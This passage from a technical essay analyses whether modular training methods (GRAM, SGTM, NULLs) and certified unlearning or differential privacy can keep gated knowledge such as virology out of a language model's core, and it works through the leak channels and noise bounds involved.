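Suppose a gated paper first raises b to 0.4, while a mask protects a completely. If the module is active on the next core batch, the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so a rises to 0.3. If the gated paper had been a pudding recipe that left b at 0, a would have risen to 0.5. After n core steps, the gap between the two values of a is

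0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ),

which approaches 0.4. When the developer deletes the module, the model predicts 0.6 instead of 1. The missing 0.4 is an effect of the gated paper, although the paper never contributed a gradient to a. If the module had been off during core batches, b would have made no difference.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a similar result in their paper on memorization sinks. They consider a two-layer linear network in which only the gated example updates the module and only core examples update the core, but the module runs on every example. After the module is deleted, the core's weights differ from those of a network that never saw the gated example, and every term in the difference contains the module's weights. The two networks' predictions differ by at least an amount proportional to N(1 − γ)^N, where N is the number of core steps since the gated example and γ is the step size.

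The full bound on the difference between the cores grows for only about 1/γ steps and then shrinks towards zero, although an informal version of the theorem has the difference growing in proportion to N. The theorem therefore proves that the cores differ but gives little information about long runs. The experiment in the same paper is better evidence that the difference grows. In a language model trained with masked gradients, removing the module harmed general predictions more as training went on. Cloud and colleagues saw severe damage of this kind in their 700-million-parameter model. Deleting the virology neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps to restore some of its performance.

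GRAM uses this channel deliberately. With p_cr at 0.2, a module was active on about 4,500 of the 800-million-parameter model's core steps. Gated text updated the core directly on roughly one-twelfth as many steps.

SGTM switches the module off for labelled core text, but Shilov and colleagues left most core text unlabelled to imitate a classifier that can confidently label only some documents. They left 75 per cent of the English stories unlabelled in the bilingual experiment, and 90 per cent of the non-biology articles in an experiment on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. So even when every Spanish story was labelled correctly, the Spanish module was active while the core learned from three quarters of the English stories. Labelling all the gated data correctly therefore does not make SGTM's core independent of that data. If the unlabelled set contains gated text, that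 text also updates the core directly.

### Optimisers, clipping and tuning

A masked gradient of zero does not always leave a parameter unchanged. In SGTM, the program sets the core's gradients to zero and then applies the optimiser. If the optimiser runs over all parameters as usual, AdamW still moves the core, because its running average of earlier core gradients is not zero. With the published settings, and leaving aside weight decay (a small pull on all parameters towards zero), the first gated step after a core step moves a core parameter by

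0.9 / √0.95 ≈ 0.92

times as much as the step before. The size of this movement doesn't depend on what the gated text contains. But it does depend on when gated batches occur and how many there are, so the core would differ from one trained without them. GRAM avoids this by running only the optimisers of the parts that received gradients.

Gradient clipping can leak some information about gated text into the core. To keep one unusual batch from causing a huge step, developers often measure the length of the whole gradient and shrink it if it exceeds a limit. Roland and colleagues use a limit of 1.0. Suppose a step combines core and virology text, and the core's gradient has length 0.8. If the virology module's gradient has length 0.6, the total is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.0, so no clipping occurs. If a more surprising virology paper raises the module's gradient to 1.5, the total is 1.7, and the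 program shrinks the core's gradient from 0.8 to 0.47. The core moves in the same direction but less far, even though the virology paper contributed nothing to the core's gradient. Clipping the core and each module separately would prevent this.

GRAM's schedule also depends on the amount of gated data. Roland and colleagues used the same total computation as an ordinary run, so in the 800-million-parameter model the oversampled gated text replaced roughly 360 million tokens of core data, or about 2 per cent. The step size falls over the last 10 per cent of all steps, including gated ones.

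Gated data has some influence on the core before training starts. To choose the peak step size and the batch size, Roland and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes, each with 12 combinations of settings, and scored them on a loss that gave half its weight to core text and half to the four gated subjects. They then extrapolated to larger models and used the same settings for every method, so the core's step size depends partly on gated data such as virology papers. For their experiments on children's stories, they used a tokeniser named after the Simple Stories dataset, which suggests that stories on the gated topics helped determine its vocabulary.

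Shilov and colleagues also adjust their models after ablation by training one extra number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, using both gated and core text. This keeps a model from seeming to have forgotten biology merely because it gives biological words unrealistically low probabilities. They adjust every model they compare, including the filtered ones. This makes the measurement fairer, but a developer who released an adjusted model would also release numbers fitted to gated text.

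These channels differ greatly in how much information they can carry. A step size with two significant figures and a batch size can together carry perhaps 20 bits, about enough to spell a four-letter word and far too little to teach anyone virology. Clipping can pass on a new number at every step, though it is hard to see how those numbers would add up to usable knowledge. Direct updates are far more worrying, since each one adjusts hundreds of millions of parameters to predict gated text better. Exact data independence rules out all of these channels, but someone worried only about misuse would stop direct updates first.

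### When the code mixes gradients

An implementation can leave open a channel that the design closes. Large training runs usually split each batch into micro-batches, add up their gradients, and then take a single step, a technique called gradient accumulation. The 800-million-parameter GRAM model used 672 sequences per step, in seven micro-batches of 12 on each of eight processors.

Suppose six rounds contain core text and the seventh contains virology papers that should update only the virology module. The software keeps one running total of gradients for each parameter. Unless the programmer prevents it, the software adds the virology gradients to the core's totals, and nobody can separate them afterwards. The core then learns from the virology papers.

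Roland and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. In uniform accumulation, all micro-batches in a step have the same permissions, and the program updates only the permitted parts at the end of the step. In heterogeneous accumulation, a step can mix kinds of text. For each micro-batch, the program runs the protected parts on detached copies of their parameters. These copies give the same output but pass no gradient back to the originals. In the experiment that compared model sizes, the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model used the heterogeneous method, and the smaller ones, including the 800-million-parameter model, used the uniform method.

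Roland and colleagues attribute the weaker modules in the uniform runs to core gradients diluting the modules' updates, which is hard to reconcile with this description. If all micro-batches in a step have the same permissions, gradients with different permissions cannot mix. The steps may have been less uniform than the description implies, or the core batches that update modules by design, under p_cr, may have been responsible. Roland and colleagues say they have not confirmed the mechanism.

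If gated gradients slipped into the core in the uniform runs, this might not have been visible in the usual scores. These scores are compute ratios, where 0.70 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model, trained on everything, did after 70 per cent of its training. At 200 million parameters, changing from uniform to heterogeneous accumulation raised GRAM's ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 on subjects with their module on. With the module off, the ratio went from 0.70 to 0.69, though there was only one run of each kind.

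Roland and colleagues were mainly concerned with performance. They regard gated gradients in the core as largely benign, because the core is large and p_as admits such gradients anyway, and they consider core gradients in the modules harmful. For data independence, only gated gradients in the core matter. A programmer can test for them by running only a step's gated micro-batches and checking that the core's gradient totals are still exactly zero.

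### How sinks collect facts from one source

In NULLs, every article updates the backbone, and Ghosal and colleagues use forgetting to explain why an article's facts still end up in its sinks. Training on an article makes both the backbone and the article's sinks better at predicting its facts. Training on other articles then disturbs what they learned. The backbone is active for all of those other articles, but a given sink neuron is active for only 100 in 8,000 of them, so it keeps more of what it learned.

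Suppose, for example, that each appearance of an article adds 1 to the score of a correct word, in the backbone and in the sinks alike, and that each later step on other text subtracts 0.02 wherever the neurons are active. After 10 appearances, each followed by 40 other steps, the backbone's contribution is

10 − 400 × 0.02 = 2.

The sinks were active for about 5 of the 400 other steps, so their contribution is 10 − 5 × 0.02 = 9.9. In a real model, the difference would also reinforce itself. Once the sinks predict the fact well, the error is small when the article next appears, so the backbone gets only small updates toward learning the fact, while training on other articles continues to erode what it had learned.

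The paper on memorization sinks contains a theorem of the same form. It sets an upper limit on what the shared neurons contribute to a memorised word's score and a lower limit on what the sinks contribute. The forgetting term for the sinks is smaller in proportion to how rarely they are active. The theorem applies to a single simplified layer in which only the outgoing weights are trained. It assumes that the memorised word is not the correct continuation of any other text, and that every other text activates the neurons in a somewhat similar way.

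Even under these assumptions, the theorem limits one word's score but does not show that the parameters are the same as they would be without the source. A contribution that decays, or that later training cancels out, still influenced the path training took. In the experiments on memorization sinks, dropping the sinks closed at least half of the gap between a model's loss on repeated and new documents, so the shared neurons may have kept a substantial part of what the model memorised. With NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues found slightly more leakage into the shared neurons when different articles' selections overlapped more, which fits the explanation.

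Different articles also share sinks. If each article has 100 sinks chosen at random from 8,000, two articles have 1.25 in common on average, and about 72 per cent of pairs share at least one. Each sink is used for about 75,000 of Wikipedia's 6 million articles. After an article is removed, the model normally uses the sinks of the most similar remaining article, and some of those sinks may have been trained on the removed article.

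The choice of source matters even more for a subject like virology. If every paper is its own source, a dangerous fact that appears in 200 papers is reinforced by all of them, and the backbone will tend to learn it as common knowledge, which is how NULLs is supposed to treat shared facts. A developer who wants to gate virology would have to treat the whole subject as one source before training.

### Absorption

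Leaving these channels open has a benefit when labels are incomplete. Nobody can label every dangerous passage in trillions of tokens, and a frozen core learns fully from any gated text that someone mistakes for core data. Cloud and colleagues noticed that gradient routing often sends unlabelled knowledge to the right place anyway. They call this absorption, and explain it in three steps:

1. Labelled gated text gives the module features that are useful for the subject in general.
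2. Those features also run on related text without labels, and improve the predictions there.
3. The remaining error is smaller, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same thing.

The third step uses the same arithmetic as the small model above. If the module already supplies 0.9 of the right answer for an unlabelled virology paper, the core learns from an error of 0.1 instead of 1.

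In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues sent the gradients for the word "California" to a single position in the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that position included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. They did not see absorption in DEMix, an older design in which only one domain's module runs in each layer at a time. This fits the explanation, since a module that is off cannot reduce the error on unlabelled text.

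To look for absorption, Shilov and colleagues switched off all masking in the bilingual SGTM model and measured the size of the gradients each test story produced in the core and the Spanish module, relative to the size of their parameters. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the Spanish module than English stories did, and larger ones there than in the core. But gradients from unlabelled Spanish still reached the core, and they were only slightly smaller than those from English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size.

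They also estimated how much the core learned this way. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent as many. Shilov and colleagues call this ratio leakage, but it measures only the average improvement in predicting Spanish, so a model with a ratio near zero could still have kept one particular sentence. The ratio fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these models are tiny.

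Absorption makes it harder to prove that the core lacks gated knowledge, because the module must be active on text that may also update the core, and its contents then affect what the core learns. If the developer turns the module off for unlabelled batches, the core no longer depends on the labelled gated data, but it learns everything it can from the unlabelled virology text. A developer with poor labels could reasonably prefer absorption.

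### What isolation costs

Roland and colleagues measured how much stricter isolation hurt performance by varying p_as and p_cr on Simple Stories, a set of about 2 million short children's stories. They gated four of its 48 topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. They tested each model on core topics, and on gated topics with the module both on and off. They then fine-tuned the ablated models for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each gated topic to see how much of the ability came back.

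With p_cr fixed at 0.5, raising p_as from 0 to 1 raised all four compute ratios, although on gated topics with the module off a higher ratio means worse removal:

- On core topics, the compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97.
- On gated topics with the module on, it rose from 0.88 to 1.04.
- On gated topics with the module off, it rose from 0.69 to 0.89.
- On gated topics after fine-tuning, it rose from 0.78 to 0.97.

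The developer wants only the first two increases. At p_as = 1, the core gains 0.07 on its own topics, but someone with the ablated model can recover nearly all of the gated ability with a little fine-tuning. At p_as = 0, the ablated model still has a ratio of 0.69. Much of this must come from ordinary stories, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same English as other stories. This model is still not exactly isolated, because with p_cr at 0.5, each of the four modules was active on about an eighth of the core batches, so gated stories could affect the core through the forward pass.

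The other experiment kept p_as at 0.3 and varied p_cr. At p_cr = 0, the core's ratio on core topics was 0.98 with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on, because modules that have never trained on core text disturb the predictions. For values from 0.4 to 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At p_cr = 1, some module was active on every core batch, and the core depended so much on having one active that its ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79. Over the whole range, gated topics became slightly harder to predict with modules off, as their ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.71. This counts as a better score, but some of the drop may reflect a worse core. It also doesn't mean the core became more independent of the gated data, since raising p_cr opened the forward channel wider.

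SGTM has a similar trade-off. In the Wikipedia experiment, strict masking was equivalent to losing about 5 per cent of the training computation on general topics, but 85 per cent on biology, even before ablation, so there was little reason to offer biologists the full model. Shilov and colleagues then let biology articles update the embeddings and the neurons' outgoing weights, and enlarged the module from 64 to 256 neurons per layer. This reduced the biology figure before ablation to 30 per cent. After ablation it was 88 per cent, so most of the biology still disappeared, but biology articles had directly updated many parameters that stay in the core.

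### Settings that would give an exact guarantee

The list of channels shows what GRAM would need for exact data independence:

- Both p_as and p_cr are 0, and any unlabelled text counts as core data and runs with all modules off.
- The core has its own optimiser, clipping limit and gradient totals, and its optimiser acts only on core batches.
- The core's batches, number of steps and step sizes do not depend on the gated data. Neither do the tokeniser and the other settings.

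Under these conditions, a core batch produces the same predictions and the same update whatever the modules contain, and a gated batch changes nothing in the core or its optimiser. The induction used for the frozen core applies again, so the core goes through the same states as it would without the gated batches. It is therefore a filtered model with modules training beside it, and it learns nothing from the gated data, including any harmless biochemistry in it.

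To meet the same conditions, SGTM would have to turn the module off for all unlabelled text and keep gated text from changing the embeddings and normalisation layers. Its optimiser would also have to skip the core on gated batches instead of giving it gradients of zero. No setting of NULLs would meet the conditions, because its backbone is designed to learn from every source.

None of the GRAM or SGTM models in the two papers meets these conditions. The experiment that varied p_as included 0 but kept p_cr at 0.5, and the one that varied p_cr included 0 but kept p_as at 0.3. SGTM's bilingual models had shared embeddings, and its Wikipedia models trained on unlabelled text with the module active. The closest model is the frozen core with adapters that Roland and colleagues trained as a comparison for GRAM, but its step size still came from the tuning that used gated subjects.

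An exact version of GRAM would probably be weakest at predicting core text with a module on, which was also the weakest result in the p_cr experiment when p_cr was 0. It may be possible to fix this without giving up the guarantee by running a module together with the core on some core batches but updating only the module, so that it learns not to disturb the core's predictions. GRAM's code already specifies separately which parts run and which parts are updated, so this would need only a new combination of those settings. It would take extra computation, since the core would learn nothing from those batches, but the core would remain independent of everything in the module.

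## Certified unlearning and what its bounds say about a whole topic

Exact isolation also keeps out harmless knowledge, so a developer might prefer to let the gated data have a little influence on the model, provided there were a proven upper limit on it. Privacy researchers have proved such limits for deleted records. The limits are useful for small models and small amounts of data, but for a whole subject in a large language model they are too loose to rule anything out.

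### What ε and δ limit

Let U be a model after unlearning and R a model trained without the deleted data. Both depend on random choices, so each has a probability distribution. The unlearning method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

P(U in S) ≤ e^ε × P(R in S) + δ, and

P(R in S) ≤ e^ε × P(U in S) + δ.

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) defined this for the removal of one record and called it certified removal. Later definitions cover the deletion of any part of the training set.

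S can stand for any property of a model, such as giving 41 °C as the temperature at which the invented Orrin virus falls apart. Suppose filtered models give that answer 60 per cent of the time and δ is negligible. Unlearned models must then give it between 56 and 64 per cent of the time if ε = 0.1, and between 36 and 76 per cent if ε = 0.5. The limits are tighter for rare events. If filtered models give the misprinted answer, 14 °C, once in 10,000 times, unlearned models can give it at most 1.65 times in 10,000 at ε = 0.5.

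δ is an allowance for failure, and it has to be tiny. A method that retrained perfectly 99,999 times in 100,000 but otherwise published the deleted data would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

The definition also limits every test that tries to tell the two kinds of model apart, as Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. Suppose an examiner receives one model, which is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, and has to say which it is. If S is the set of models that the examiner would call unlearned, the first inequality means that the rate of correct detections is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. With δ = 0, the best possible test has these limits:

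| ε | e^ε | Highest share of correct guesses | Highest detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.996% |

An ε of 10 is therefore almost no protection against a good enough test.

The bound holds whatever the examiner does with the model, including fine-tuning it, because the result depends on the deleted data only through the model. If an attacker with a given budget can extract a recipe from one retrained model in 100, the same attack works on at most 1.65 unlearned models in 100 at ε = 0.5. The bound also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no benchmark score does. But it is relative to R, so it doesn't help if an attacker can derive the recipe from the core data alone.

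R need not be a good model either. Many definitions require only that some procedure without access to the deleted data would produce nearly the same distribution. A method that replaced every model with random numbers would satisfy these definitions with ε = 0. Dolgova and Stich (2026) note in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that a certificate guarantees indistinguishability but not high accuracy.

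### Correcting the model and hiding the error

Guo and colleagues' method is for linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. The training loss is convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl, and a penalty on large weights, of strength λ, ensures that the bowl has a single lowest point w\*. Training finds that point. Removing an example changes the shape of the bowl a little, so the lowest point moves. The method has three steps:

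1. **Correct the weights.** The new weights are w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹Δ. Here Δ is the gradient of the removed example's share of the loss at w\*, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the remaining loss curves in each direction. This is called a Newton step.
2. **Bound the error.** The gradient of the remaining loss is zero only at its lowest point, so the gradient at w⁻ measures how far the correction missed. For n examples, Guo and colleagues prove that its length is at most 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)), where C limits the gradient from any one example and γ limits how fast the curvature changes.
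3. **Add noise.** Random noise in proportion to this bound hides the remaining error.

In a simple case of the first step, a model has one weight and predicts the mean of 10, 12, 14 and 20, which is 14. With half the squared error as the loss and no penalty, removing the 20 gives Δ = 14 − 20 = −6 and H = 3. The new weight is 14 − 6/3 = 12, exactly the mean of the other three. The step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, so least-squares regression needs no noise.

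Logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, has C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the remaining gradient is at most 0.01. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random linear term to the loss during the original training. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, each coefficient of that term needs a standard deviation of about 0.1. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) describes another common option, adding noise directly to the corrected weights.

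Noise is necessary even when the corrected weights are very close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues give an example in which one weight is exactly zero unless the deleted record was in the training data. If unlearning shrinks that weight from 1 to 0.001, the model nearly matches the retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the record was used.

All of this relies on convexity. The loss has a known minimum curvature in every direction, so H has an inverse and the correction can't be huge. The loss also has only one lowest point, so a small gradient means the model is near the retrained solution. A deep network's loss has many low points, flat directions and ridges. Two training runs on the same data can end far apart, and we can't tell from a small gradient which low point retraining would have reached.

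Even for a linear model, deleting a whole subject makes the bound much looser. GRAM's virology data came to about 40 million tokens, or roughly 39,000 training sequences of 1,024 tokens each. If the developer removes m examples in one step, the same derivation puts a factor of m² into the bound, which is about 1.5 billion for m = 39,000. Removing them one at a time gives a tighter bound, which grows in proportion to the number of removals, but a bound of 0.01 for one removal would still grow to 390 after 39,000 removals.

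### Noise in 800 million dimensions

Suppose that someone did manage to prove that an unlearned language model is close to a retrained one. The usual way to turn a distance into a certificate is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds independent, normally distributed noise to every parameter. If the two models are at most a distance D apart, and ε is below 1, it is enough for the noise to have standard deviation

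σ = D × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For D = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is 4.84, so σ = 0.1 × 4.84 / 0.5 ≈ 0.97. A model with 800 million parameters would receive noise with a total length of

0.97 × √800,000,000 ≈ 27,000.

If the parameters are typically about 0.02 in size, the model's parameter vector has a length of about 570. The noise would be nearly 50 times as large and would erase everything the model had learned.

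A distance of 0.1 is very small for a model of this size. Spread evenly, it would change each parameter by 0.0000035, and the noise on each would be about 270,000 times as large. The developer needs this much noise because the difference might not be spread evenly. An examiner who knew its direction could measure only that direction, so the noise there must be about ten times the whole distance. The developer does not know the direction, so must add the same amount of noise in every direction.

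To keep the noise to 0.002, a tenth of a typical parameter, the developer would have to prove a distance of at most 0.0002.

### Certificates for deep networks

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) introduces noisy fine-tuning, a way to certify unlearning in deep networks without locating the retrained solution. The method makes no assumptions about the loss or the original training. In its main version, the developer first shrinks the parameter vector if its length exceeds C₀, so that any two starting models are within 2C₀ of each other. The developer then takes T training steps on the remaining data, clipping each gradient to length C₁ and adding noise to every parameter. The deleted data affect only the starting point, which becomes harder to infer with each addition of noise. Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards restores some of the lost accuracy.

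Without a penalty on large weights, the noise needed at each step has variance

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T),

where η is the step size. It is smallest when T = C₀/(ηC₁). For an 800-million-parameter model of length 570, with η = 0.001, C₁ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that means 570,000 steps with noise of about 15 on every parameter at every step. GRAM's entire training took about 23,500 steps.

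Koloskova and colleagues tested much smaller networks, with about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They deleted a random tenth of the data at ε = 1. On CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning took 10 passes over the data to reach 40 per cent accuracy, compared with 18 passes for retraining, and 23 passes to reach 50 per cent, compared with 30. In the run they plotted, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy phase and then recovered quickly.

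Koloskova and colleagues also used a larger network, ResNet-18, but froze the part pretrained on public images and applied unlearning only to a new three-layer head. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen part was never trained on the deleted data. The advantage over retraining was smaller here. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the method took 32 passes to reach 60 per cent accuracy and retraining took 34. They expect very large models to be harder still. Their aim is to remove particular training examples, which they distinguish from removing a concept such as Harry Potter.

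Dolgova and Stich saw the effect of size when they applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20 and did not recover in 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They address this by dividing the parameter space into blocks and adding noise to one block at a time. The noise on each parameter stays the same, but with k equal blocks the total length of the noise at each step falls by a factor of √k. In a test that deleted one CIFAR-10 class, their method reached 83.4 per cent test accuracy in under a minute, while retraining reached 86.1 per cent in 46 minutes. For the 800-million-parameter example, ten blocks would reduce the length of the noise only from 27,000 to about 8,700.

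Part of the improvement came from a weaker guarantee. Dolgova and Stich replaced the worst-case distance, 2C₀, with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. They trained ten pairs of models, one with the deleted data and one without, using the same random choices for both, and picked a conservative value from the measured distances. They state that the certificate is conditional on this value, but ten pairs give it only weak support. If all ten distances fall below a threshold, one can be 95 per cent confident only that at least 74 per cent of all such pairs would. Showing with the same confidence that no more than a fraction δ = 0.00001 of pairs exceed the threshold would take about 300,000 pairs.

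Dolgova and Stich also argue that unlearning with a worst-case certificate can't save much work over retraining. If the guarantee holds for every starting model, it holds for a random one too. Suppose unlearning takes far fewer steps than retraining and almost always gives an accurate model. Then the same few steps from random weights must usually give an accurate model too, which would be a faster way to retrain. By this argument, someone who starts from random weights should also get some of the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured.

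Two other lines of work prove stronger mathematical results under assumptions that language models do not meet. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) uses repeated Newton steps and noise shaped to fit the data, with proofs for linear models with convex losses. It shows that the original and retrained solutions are close if the retrained model predicts the deleted data well. This is reassuring for someone who deletes a few ordinary records, but not for a developer gating knowledge of virology, who wants the filtered model to predict virology poorly. The bound is loosest in that case.

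The other result concerns gradient ascent, which takes a training step in the direction that raises the loss on the deleted data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that one step of the right size works for a two-layer network, mainly for a single deleted example. Their proof assumes that the examples have almost nothing in common, which is not true of virology papers. Their standard of success is also different, though it too is written with ε and δ. It requires the unlearned model's weights to point in nearly the same direction as those of some model that nearly satisfies the conditions training tends towards on the remaining data. A retrained model would also meet this standard, but two models that meet it are not necessarily indistinguishable.

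*SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates in a way that is more relevant to misuse. It bounds how much knowledge an attacker can recover by changing a model's weights by a limited amount, and shows that the bound carries over to any model nearly indistinguishable from the one analysed. A language-model developer could use this result only after obtaining an ordinary certificate, which is the more difficult step.

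### Differential privacy and groups of records

A developer can also limit every record's influence from the start, rather than removing data afterwards. Differential privacy does this by requiring the same two (ε, δ) inequalities to hold between the distributions of models trained on any two datasets that differ in one record. As Guo and colleagues point out, deleting a record from such a model requires no further work, because the model is already nearly indistinguishable from one trained without that record.

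The standard method computes a gradient for each record, clips it to a fixed maximum length, sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. With a large batch, what the records have in common adds up to more than the noise, while the noise hides anything peculiar to one record.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each. The researchers prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and found none that it continued from memory. Training this way made the model much less accurate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2, while Gemma 3, a model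 of similar size without the privacy guarantee, scored 39.8.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the protected information fills more than one sequence. Koloskova and colleagues cite the standard rule for groups. If training is (ε, δ)-private for one record, then for k records it is

(kε, k × e^(kε) × δ)-private.

For GRAM's virology data, k is about 39,000. A guarantee of ε = 2 per sequence becomes ε ≈ 78,000 for the topic, and e^78,000 has nearly 34,000 digits. Multiplying any realistic probability by it gives far more than 1, so the inequality rules out no outcome. GRAM also sampled virology at three times its natural rate. Counting repeated sequences as separate records, as VaultGemma's guarantee does, would raise ε to about 234,000.

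The second part of the rule fails much sooner. With VaultGemma's values, the new δ is 0.53 for 10 sequences and more than 4 for 11. Since δ is an allowance on a probability, a value of 1 or more means no guarantee. The simple rule therefore does not cover a document of about 11,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper. A more exact calculation would extend the guarantee somewhat, but not to anywhere near 39,000 sequences.

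Google also could not realistically fix this by adding more noise. To bring ε for the topic down to 2, each sequence would need an ε of about 0.00005, which takes at least 39,000 times as much noise. Keeping the same ratio of noise to data would then require batches 39,000 times as large, or about 20 trillion tokens per step, which is more than the 13 trillion tokens in VaultGemma's whole training set.

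There is direct evidence that VaultGemma learned widely repeated facts, which a bound that permits everything cannot show. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, write that the model can generally supply a fact that appears in many sequences but essentially does not know a fact that appears in just one. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the accuracy of factual claims in different models' writing. On topics in AI, VaultGemma scored 43 per cent, Gemma 3 scored 52, and GPT-2, an older and slightly larger model, scored 28. On science topics, the scores were 40, 50 and 39.

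Differentially private training would probably hide a misprinted temperature that appeared in one sequence of one gated paper, but it would not hide how viruses enter cells, which thousands of papers explain. Differential privacy lets a model learn what many records share, and that includes most of a subject such as virology.

Tiwari and colleagues raised the same objection when they chose separate modules over differential privacy for access control. Each of their security domains contained between 3,000 and 900,000 text samples, so a guarantee for a whole domain would have ruined accuracy. They think differential privacy is better suited to a service with millions of users whose data all need protection, because training one module per user would cost too much.

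Certified unlearning doesn't multiply ε by k because, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues explain, its ε already applies to the whole deleted set, however large. The set's size still matters, because removing more data generally moves the retrained model further from the original. A certificate with ε = 1 for all of virology would be meaningful if anyone could obtain one for a language model that still worked.

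### Noise on the leaking updates alone

Gated text directly updated GRAM's core on only about 380 steps, so a developer could add noise on those steps alone. This assumes for now that gated data affect the core in no other way. On each of the 380 steps, the developer clips the gated gradient to length c and adds Gaussian noise to every core parameter. Later steps on core text cannot weaken the guarantee, because they use only that text and parameters that already contain the noise.

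When Gaussian noise is added at every step, 380 steps that could each shift the core's gradient by c count as one shift of c × √380 ≈ 19.5c. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula for the Gaussian mechanism then gives noise of about 189c on every parameter at each step. Even if all 380 gated gradients pointed in the same direction, they would add up to only 380c, while the noise in that direction would add up to about 3,700c, ten times as much.

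The core would therefore learn almost nothing from gated text, and the noise would damage what it had learned from core text. Masking the 380 gradients would be simpler and would block this route completely. Under any training method, a guarantee with a small ε for the whole topic limits what the core can learn from gated text, because a visible improvement that core text could not produce would distinguish the core from a filtered one. VaultGemma can learn despite its noise because its guarantee hides one sequence among hundreds of thousands. When the guarantee has to hide all the gated text at once, there are no other gated sequences to learn from.

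A guarantee for each paper is a more reasonable goal. The core could then learn general biochemistry from many papers while a dangerous detail found in only one stayed hidden. This would not remove virology as a topic, and GRAM has too little gated text for the approach to work well. Its virology data would fill less than a tenth of a single VaultGemma batch, so the noise would probably hide even what the papers have in common.

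To prove any such bound, a developer would also have to show that gated data reach the core only through the noisy steps. Dolgova and Stich make a similar point about adding noise to only some of a model's parameters. Information about the deleted data may be anywhere in the model, so this approach requires a separate proof that the other parameters contain none of it. Gated data could also influence GRAM's core during the roughly 4,500 core steps that ran with a module active. Adding noise to those steps too would interfere with ordinary learning and raise the noise needed at each step by a factor of about 3.6. Keeping the modules off on core batches would be a better way to prevent this influence.

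The other possibility is to train GRAM as usual and add noise once at the end. That requires a proven limit on the distance between the core and a filtered model trained with the same random choices. Without convexity, small differences can grow at every step. A difference that grew by just 0.1 per cent per step would be 16 billion times larger after 23,500 steps. The real distance might be far smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show that training brings nearby models back together.

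No one seems to have published an attempt at either approach for a modular language model. Tiwari and colleagues extend their definition of non-interference to probabilistic protection, the form such a bound would take, but their system relies on isolation. Roland and colleagues offer no formal bound for GRAM and compare it with filtered models by experiment.

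## How closely the gated model matches one trained without the data

Without a proven bound, researchers have to judge retrain equivalence by training filtered models and comparing them with the ablated one. Several teams have done this, and the two kinds of model often have very similar average scores. How strongly this supports equivalence depends on what the teams measured and how many models they trained.

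### Compute ratio

A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, because the same improvement takes much more computation late in training than early on. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a point in the training of a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. They measure the baseline's loss on each kind of text about 100 times during training and fit a curve to the results:

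L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for s gives the step at which the baseline had a given loss ℓ:

L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

The compute ratio of a model M on that kind of text is then

CR(M) = L⁻¹(loss of M) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline).

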